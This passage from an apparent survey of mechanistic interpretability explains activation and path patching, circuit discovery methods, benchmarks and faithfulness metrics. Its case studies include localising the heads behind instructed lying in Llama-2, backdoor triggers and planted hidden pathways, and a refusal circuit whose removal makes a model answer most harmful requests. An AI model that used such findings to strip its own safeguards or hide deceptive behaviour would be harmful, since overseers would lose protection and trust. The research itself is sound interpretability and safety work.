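| | Clean output into corrupted run, one head | Clean output into corrupted run, both heads | Corrupted output into clean run, one head | Corrupted output into clean run, both heads |
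|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Both heads are required | −2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, patches activations from a clean run into a corrupted run to test whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a head is necessary to maintain it. When the behaviour requires two heads together, patching one head at a time detects them only with noising. When either head is enough, as with backup heads, only denoising detects them.

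Patching a clean activation into a head can leave the corrupted run's answer unchanged even when that head carries relevant information. This happens when the model needs two heads together, because patching either one alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, says that an unchanged answer means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that doesn't follow in this case.

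When components work in sequence, denoising can miss the earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the word vectors, the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's activation from the clean run is enough because that activation already reflects the earlier steps. A late head with a recovery score of 1 may therefore just be passing on a result that earlier components computed. Path patching, which limits a patch to one route between components, can distinguish such a head from one that computes the result itself.

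### How the set-up changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on choices that researchers had treated as details. They always patched activations from a clean run into a corrupted one.

Zhang and Nanda first compared adding noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, on 145 pairs of factual prompts, adding noise reproduced the peak that Meng and colleagues had seen in the MLP layers, at around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was between a fifth and half as high and barely stood out.

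Results on the name task in GPT-2 small suggest a reason. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap, they attend just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that signal which name to avoid gave a recovery of 1.04 after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one early head that helps with the task appear to harm it. Noise probably does more than remove information, because it puts the model in a state that training never produced. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate, since word swaps produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic problems.

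Patching results also depend on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, they found only one of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed the first mention of both names, they found all three with almost every version of the method. The two experiments trace different information because the first change alters which name is correct, while the second alters which names are available to copy.

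Measuring effects by probability can make it hard to detect heads that oppose the right answer. In the word-swap experiment, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which meant a fall of at least 0.027. They missed one known opposing head, which lowered the probability by 0.022, but detected it when they used the logit difference. Probability can also exaggerate a head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

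Both papers recommend the logit difference, but it can produce false positives. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer's logit is usually much higher than the right answer's, so a patch that simply damages the model makes its prediction less confident and narrows the gap. In a refusal experiment, a head that garbles the model's helpful reply could look as if it restored refusal. Reporting the two logits separately would show whether the refusal word's logit rose.

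Some experiments patch a window of neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each MLP layer alone and adding up the effects. Using Meng and colleagues' noise and probability measure, they found that windows of three, five and ten layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed single-layer effects. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, so the result describes the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

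### Patching a lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) made an early attempt to trace a safety-relevant behaviour to individual heads. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat to label simple statements true or false. The model was usually right with an ordinary system prompt and nearly always wrong with one that told it to lie. Its accuracy when told to lie was far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it knew the answers.

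They then patched attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 token positions. Patching every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on science facts from about 2% to 63%. When they left heads out of the patch one at a time, accuracy fell for only 46 of them, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy further, to 83%, perhaps because the full set included heads that pushed the model away from the honest answer.

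Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using 50 statements on one topic, but the patch also worked, to varying degrees, on other topics and with other instructions to lie. On statements about inventions, it raised accuracy only from 20% to 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model. The selection was coarse because accuracy on 50 statements changes in steps of 2 percentage points, so a head that shifts the logits without changing any answers would look irrelevant. They report no comparison with random sets of 46 heads.

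They patched in the other direction too, and the results depend on the instruction. These are their figures for science facts.

| Instruction to lie | Honest model | Lying model | Lying model with honest heads | Honest model with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long description of a deceitful AI | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| "Answer … in a deceptive manner" | 96.2% | 8.2% | 88.7% | 71.1% |

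With the long instruction, the 46 heads close more than 80% of the gap in either direction. With the short one, they close 91% of the gap when patched into the lying model, but only 29% when patched into the honest model. So under the short instruction, these heads are nearly sufficient to restore correct answers, but other parts of the model can mostly maintain correct answers without them. Patching in only one direction would not have revealed this difference.

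It is also unclear what the heads pass on. The honest and lying runs contained the same statement, so the patch might have carried an instruction to be honest, a judgement that the statement is true, or the answer "True". Campbell and colleagues leave these possibilities open. One could separate them by patching from an honest run on a different statement. The model should then answer the new statement correctly if the heads carry the instruction, or repeat the answer to the old statement if they carry the answer.

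In newer work on refusal, Chu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment, patching the detection heads' outputs in both directions between harmful and neutral prompts. In all six models, putting harmful outputs into the neutral run closed more of the gap than putting neutral outputs into the harmful run. This would be expected if other components also pass information about the harmful word to the refusal heads. The detection heads could then produce much of the effect on their own, but removing their signal would have less effect while the other components were still active. Non-linear responses in later layers could produce a similar asymmetry.

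### Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

These experiments all measure one predicted word. Patching is harder with a reasoning model, which may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses. The clean and corrupted runs soon contain different text, so a position in one has no obvious match in the other. If a patch changes an early token, every later token may change too, and the head then affects the output through the written text as well as through the activations. A researcher can force the model to keep the original text, but that blocks one of the routes through which the head normally affects the output.

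In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) deal with the mismatch by patching from many positions into one. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on maths word problems. In the clean run, a worked example led the model to reason step by step, while in the corrupted run the example gave only an answer. Both examples contained the phrase "The answer is", which marked a comparable point in the two runs.

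For each token of the reasoning, they inserted each head's output, one head at a time, into the corrupted run just after "The answer is". Each token position took about 30 seconds to compute, so a 50-token solution would take about 25 minutes. Because the results for single tokens were noisy, they averaged them by part of speech, with separate scores for nouns, numbers and several kinds of verb. They measured how close the whole distribution of next-token probabilities came to that of the clean run. They also measured how much of the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer returned, which is a recovery score like the one above.

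No single head moved the model meaningfully towards the clean run. Dura and colleagues therefore patched the top three heads for each part of speech all at once, which did have an effect. Activations from a different problem also helped, though less, and random numbers did not. The result with a different problem is more informative, because random numbers are unlike anything the model produces. It suggests that some of what the heads carry is not specific to the problem. This could be a general aid to reasoning, or simply the form an answer should take.

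They then zeroed the heads to test whether the model needs them. Accuracy with reasoning fell from 65.6% to 0% when they zeroed the heads chosen by the first measure, and to 37.5% when they zeroed random heads. But zeroing the chosen heads also cut accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%, while zeroing random heads made no difference. The chosen heads therefore matter for arithmetic whether or not the model reasons in words. Some of the model's errors had little to do with reasoning, such as confusing the worked example with the question. The test used only 32 problems, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points.

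This method traces what earlier reasoning contributes to the first token of an answer, but not how a head changes the course of that reasoning. This is a serious gap for refusal, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that some of the decision forms during the chain of thought.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A head's output may contain several kinds of information, so researchers sometimes patch only part of it. They choose a direction $v$ of length 1 in the activation space and change the activation only along that direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

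$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patch produces the desired answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The three values play different parts:

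- The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output.
- The second affects the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.
- The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches from a run in which the input was 5. Patching the third value changes the output to 5. Patching only the first value doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on it. Patching only the second doesn't either, because it is 0 in both runs.

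We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values are $(1,0,1)$ in one run and $(5,0,5)$ in the other, so their positions along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, times $v$, which is $(2,2,0)$. The hidden values become $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value gives the same output, even though $v$ doesn't involve that value. The first value is disconnected from the output, but it differs between the runs. Patching along $v$ uses that difference to move the dormant second value from 0 to 2, which changes the output.

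Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They looked for a direction that carries the position of the right name, first in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and then in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher.

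| Patch | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly helped the right name, but replacing one direction within the layer removed nearly half of that name's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. The residual stream direction passed the equivalent test, in which they removed the part that doesn't affect the name-copying heads' queries. It was also similar to the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

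### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the test that rejects the MLP direction would also reject the third value in the copying network, a value everyone agrees is genuine.

The output weights are $(0,2,1)$, and the part of the third direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that part alone, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This is a loss of four fifths of the effect, so by this test the third value is an illusion too. Wu and colleagues argue that activations in distributed representations ordinarily vary along directions that later weights map to zero.

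The calculation is right, and it shows that a large drop in this test isn't enough to establish an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had conceded part of this point in a footnote, which says that the distinction between genuine and dormant directions in the copying network is artificial. Rotating the hidden values can make the two directions swap roles.

The other objections concern the experiments. In GPT-2 small, the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. A large drop in the right name's lead can also mean very little. If its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the lead has gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper by noting that several components usually share a task, so one that removes half the lead would be important.

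Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say such a direction may only insert the other prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The patched lies may have the same problem.

Neither side thinks the MLP layer normally supplies the name's position, so they disagree less than their language suggests. Makelov and colleagues' better evidence doesn't depend on the disputed test. Replacing the whole layer had almost no effect, and they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A direction that works in a random layer can't be evidence of what the model learned to do there. The route a patch uses may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but an explanation of a head's role has to describe the route the model normally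 uses.

Wu and colleagues also found that DAS can miss heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, they looked for the name's position in the outputs of individual heads in layer 8. They found no direction in any single head's output that changed any answers, even though earlier work had identified two heads in that layer as responsible. Using those two heads together changed fewer than 20% of answers, and the effect approached its full size only when they included all the heads.

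### Activations the model never produces

Replacing a head's whole output avoids mixing two runs within that output, but it still combines that head's response to a harmful request with the rest of the model's response to a harmless one. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that such mixtures can easily fall outside the model's normal range. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured activations from three common kinds of intervention in real models, including DAS, and all three diverged from the models' usual distribution.

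An unusual activation is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway, or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether an activation counts as harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being tested.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can tell the difference by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual activation could trigger them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them.

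Measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones is the obvious check, but it worked badly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal activation ranked a patch that worked through a planted pathway as more unusual than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger change. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags suspicious patches using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Liu and Chen found that measure inconsistent across models and tasks. The library also labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is large enough, so it would give the same label to a genuine success with an unusual activation.

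Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They forced each later MLP neuron to stay within its range on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the patched model's preference disappeared. This measure ranked patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above genuine successes 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. In the three larger models, it did so only 39% to 70% of the time when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their activations was abnormal.

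In unmodified models, none of the successful patches that replaced the whole residual stream at one position depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. For other standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful patches did. Patches found by an optimiser are more suspect. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on abnormal neuron activity.

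The check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that depend on unusual combinations of normal values, so it would have missed almost all pathways of this kind. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it couldn't detect a hidden pathway that runs through later attention heads. Liu and Chen also didn't patch single heads. Patching a single head leaves more of the original run in place than replacing the whole residual stream, and could create more unusual combinations.

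## From single heads to circuits

Patching heads one at a time shows which heads matter, but not how they work together. A circuit is a hypothesis about which components carry out a behaviour and how they are connected, and a good one also gives each component a role. The connections matter in practice. If the toy refusal head depends on a danger signal that an earlier head writes at the word "poison", a rewording that the earlier head misses will also weaken the refusal head, and retraining the refusal head alone may not help.

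### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. Path patching changes it only for a chosen receiver, such as another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique, which takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
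2. Run a contrasting prompt and save the sending head's output.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Save the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the saved query, key or value into the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

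Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks any route through them. MLP layers still recompute, so the result includes any changes they make to the signal before it reaches the receiver.

In the poisoning example, the logit difference was 4 on the harmful prompt. Suppose that replacing an earlier head's whole output lowers it to 1. With path patching, replacing only the earlier head's input to the refusal head's key might lower it to 1.5, while replacing only its input to the value lowers it to 3.8. The earlier head then works mainly by drawing the refusal head's attention to "poison", and has little influence on what the refusal head copies from there. Single-head patching would have identified both heads, but not how the earlier one affects the refusal head.

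### The indirect-object circuit

Many of these studies use a name task from Wang and colleagues called indirect object identification. A typical prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average difference of 3.56. For contrasting prompts, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice.

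Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Path patching from each head to the logits showed that three heads strongly increased the correct name's lead and two strongly reduced it. The three helpful heads, called name movers, had an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the residual stream at various names through each head's OV circuit and on to the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

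Wang and colleagues then investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they replaced the output these heads send to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John", so the four heads normally reduce attention to the repeated name. By path patching into the values of those four heads, they then found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

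| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
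| Name mover | 3 | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads in this circuit show that a head's standard label can be correct without predicting what the head contributes there. They passed the standard test on repeated random tokens, but later heads in the circuit use their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

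Wang and colleagues worked out the role of the S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") in the most detail. They suspected that these heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. To separate the signals, they patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with different names, swapped positions, or both. The right name's lead closely followed

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

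where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured lead was −3.16. The average error was 7% of the normal lead. Few claims about a head's role come with a numerical prediction this specific, although Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to the same six measurements that it describes.

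They discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. To their surprise, removing all three known name movers reduced the correct name's lead by only 5%, so they repeated the path patching with those heads removed and found eight others that had become important. Four behaved much like name movers, but others copied both names or favoured "John". Because of this self-repair, an analysis of the intact model alone would have missed about a third of the circuit.

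Some of the connections between heads also show up in the model's weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures the overlap between the directions one head can write to and the directions another head's query, key or value can read from. In GPT-2 small, the score runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. An S-inhibition head had some of its highest scores with the queries of a name mover and two backup heads, and previous-token heads scored highly with the keys of induction heads. Because computing the score requires no prompts, this support doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' choice of sentences. It is only partial, however, because the 20 highest scores for values did not include the link from the repetition-detecting heads to the S-inhibition heads. When Yamagiwa and colleagues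 repeated the test for duplicate-token heads, they replaced one of the original three with a head that scored higher.

A circuit should also predict when the model will fail. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, and that their account doesn't fully explain the model's behavior on them, because the S-inhibition heads also start attending to the second "Mary".

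### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit. Let $F$ be the right answer's average lead when everything outside a chosen set of components is mean-ablated. Wang and colleagues propose three tests.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit $C$ to perform like the full model $M$, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. The circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" had a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

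*Completeness* requires the two to stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose either of two heads is enough to keep the refusal logit difference at 4, and it falls to −2 without both. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. Remove that head from both the circuit and the model, and the circuit falls to −2 while the model stays at 4. The gap of 6 reveals the missing head.

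*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to earn its place. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Testing $v$ after removing $K$ gives backup heads a chance to show their effect.

The name circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads passed only narrowly, with effects as small as 1% of the normal lead. The circuit is incomplete, in ways Wang and colleagues could not interpret. It looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging subsets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the normal lead.

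Faithfulness alone would have been misleading. A simpler circuit with half the heads, and no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit, but it failed the easier completeness tests that the larger circuit passed. All these scores were also measured with the MLP layers left intact. The model could still do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of those later layers were removed together, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

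### Automated search

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of hand-designed experiments to study one simple task in a small model. Automated methods try to find the relevant connections without that work. They usually treat the model as a graph in which each head or MLP layer has a connection, or edge, to every later one.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces the signal along an edge with the signal from a contrasting prompt. If the change in the model's output, usually measured by KL divergence, is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. The procedure is easy to understand, but it needs at least one run per edge, and the result can depend on the order of testing. When two routes can each support a behaviour, ACDC may delete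 the one it tests first because the other still works. It then has to keep the second route, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete because it omits the first.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. Let $h_u$ be the output of an earlier component $u$, let $x_v$ be the input to a later component $v$, and let $L$ be the measured behaviour, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

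$$\Delta L \approx \left(h_u^{\text{corrupted}} - h_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges there are. It assumes that $L$ changes in a straight line as the signal changes, which is often false. Suppose the logit difference is $4 \times \min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is the strength of a danger signal. The signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching it removes all 4 logits. But at $a = 3$ the gradient is zero, because a slightly weaker signal would make no difference, and EAP scores the edge at zero.

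EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx \left(h_u^{\text{corrupted}} - h_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{point } k}$$

In the example, the gradient is 4 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 4/3. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives −4, the right answer. In real networks many signals change together, so the estimate for a single edge is rarely exact.

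*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. This is a reasonable way to save compute, but the approximation can produce less faithful circuits for a given number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared methods on one task in models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful.

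Some evaluations instead test whether a method recovers a circuit that people found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns how much noise each component can tolerate, beat ACDC and other methods at recovering the name circuit but lost to ACDC on a task about comparing years. But the hand-found name circuit is incomplete, so this kind of test would penalize a method for finding a head that Wang and colleagues missed.

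### Standings on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, avoids this problem by scoring circuits on how well they reproduce behaviour. It covers four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks that include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. MIB replaces everything outside a circuit $C$ with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculates

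$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Each method supplies circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

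CPR and CMD can disagree badly. A set of circuits with $f = 1$ at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If $f$ is instead 0 for half the range of sizes and 2 for the other half, the CPR is still 1, but the CMD is also 1. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that CPR suits finding components that do a task well, while CMD suits explaining what the whole model does. CMD is therefore more relevant to explaining a head's role.

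In that shared task, whose results appeared in November 2025, one team got the best CPR scores by averaging several methods. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the averaged method scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team got especially good CMD scores by resampling the data and discarding edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign.

By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) had the highest average CPR, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for every component or edge. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to increase the right answer's lead. One training run therefore ranks the parts for circuits of every size.

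A perfect copy of the model would get a CPR of 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out heads that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) makes the newest comparison, using circuits of whole components on MIB's public test data. Its method, JuntaLearner, had an average CMD of about 0.24 over 12 combinations of model and task, while the circuits released by Arora and colleagues averaged about 0.92. Random circuits averaged about 0.72 in the 2025 shared task, which used different test data. The comparison with chance is therefore rough, but Arora and colleagues' method, which leads on CPR, may be no better than chance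 at matching the full model's strength of preference. On average, it did recover the behaviour with smaller circuits than JuntaLearner.

JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and can hold some later heads at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate for the patched ones. On the name task, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads alone, the backup heads looked more important than the name movers (0.74 versus 0.14). Averaging over sets in which some later heads stayed fixed reversed the order, with scores of 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the name movers.

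They also measured how much of a task's performance is lost when the circuit itself is patched, and subtracted the average loss on other tasks. On one Qwen3 model, a version of EAP-IG was among the best at disabling four of five tasks, but for three tasks it harmed other tasks more than the target. Many of its top heads were the same across tasks. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with default settings scored 0.48 on the measure that subtracts losses on other tasks, barely above the 0.47 for exact patching of single heads. Its advantage is clearer in running time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97.

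### SafeSeek and circuits for refusal

MIB's tasks have one right next token. In *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues tried to extract circuits for safety behaviour from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They attach a mask to each unit, which can be a whole attention head or a neuron, and learn which units to keep. In its general form, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y \mid x)\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

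The first term keeps the masked model's output close to the unmasked model's output, and the second penalises every unit $u$ whose mask $m_u$ stays on. For refusal, two masks were learned together, one for a small circuit that refuses harmful requests and one for a large remainder that keeps the model's other abilities without refusing.

Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons in the Llama model raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. These heads and neurons are therefore important to refusal, and removing them did noticeable but limited damage to other abilities.

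Yu and colleagues also removed everything except a sparse circuit of 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons. The circuit gave no harmful answers, and they conclude that it is enough to enforce safety. The evidence for that is weaker because, as in the refusal cliff experiments, the score counts only harmful answers, and a model that has lost more than 99% of its heads could easily refuse every request or write nonsense.

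The removed and kept sets also differ, although *SafeSeek* treats both as the model's safety circuit. In a model with 1,024 heads, the removed set contains about 31 heads and the kept set about 3. These sizes don't contradict each other, because a few heads can be enough to produce refusals even if many more must be removed to stop them, but they leave two different answers to which heads make up the safety circuit.

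The choice of unit also matters. Removing heads alone had a much smaller effect than removing heads and neurons together, even though the search selected nearly three times as many heads. Removing neurons alone worked almost as well as removing both. Yu and colleagues use "neurons" here to mean individual outputs of weight matrices, including those inside attention layers, so these results don't rule out a role for attention. But they suggest that whole heads are too coarse a unit for isolating refusal in this model.

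Their experiments on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, are more convincing. Removing 0.42% of neurons cut the success rate of one backdoor from 100% to 0%, with little change in general ability. They also show how such a result can mislead. When they left out a step that forces each mask to be fully on or off during training, the backdoor disappeared again, but the model had stopped working, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from 72% to 0%.

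None of these circuits comes with an explanation like the one for the name task. The masks show which units to keep, but not what each head reads, what it sends to the next head, or what would make it fail. Path patching within the small circuit would be a practical next step, since its three heads are few enough to study by hand.

### Scores that depend on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: the size of the units, whether to ablate units or connections, what to replace them with, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven well-known studies it compares made all the same choices.

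Ablating connections instead of whole heads changed the name circuit's score, and so did using resampled outputs instead of averages. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection between the circuit's 26 heads intact, including those they did not include in their description. Ablating every connection outside that description tests the circuit they proposed.

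Testing a circuit by restoring a signal can also be more lenient than testing it by destroying one. If a researcher runs a corrupted prompt and patches clean outputs into the circuit's heads, the clean information can spread through connections outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

The replacement even changes what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because an average over normal prompts would still contain the information that some name is repeated. A circuit given that information could score well without any heads that detect repetition. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects both the circuit and the method used to test it.

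### Several circuits for one behaviour

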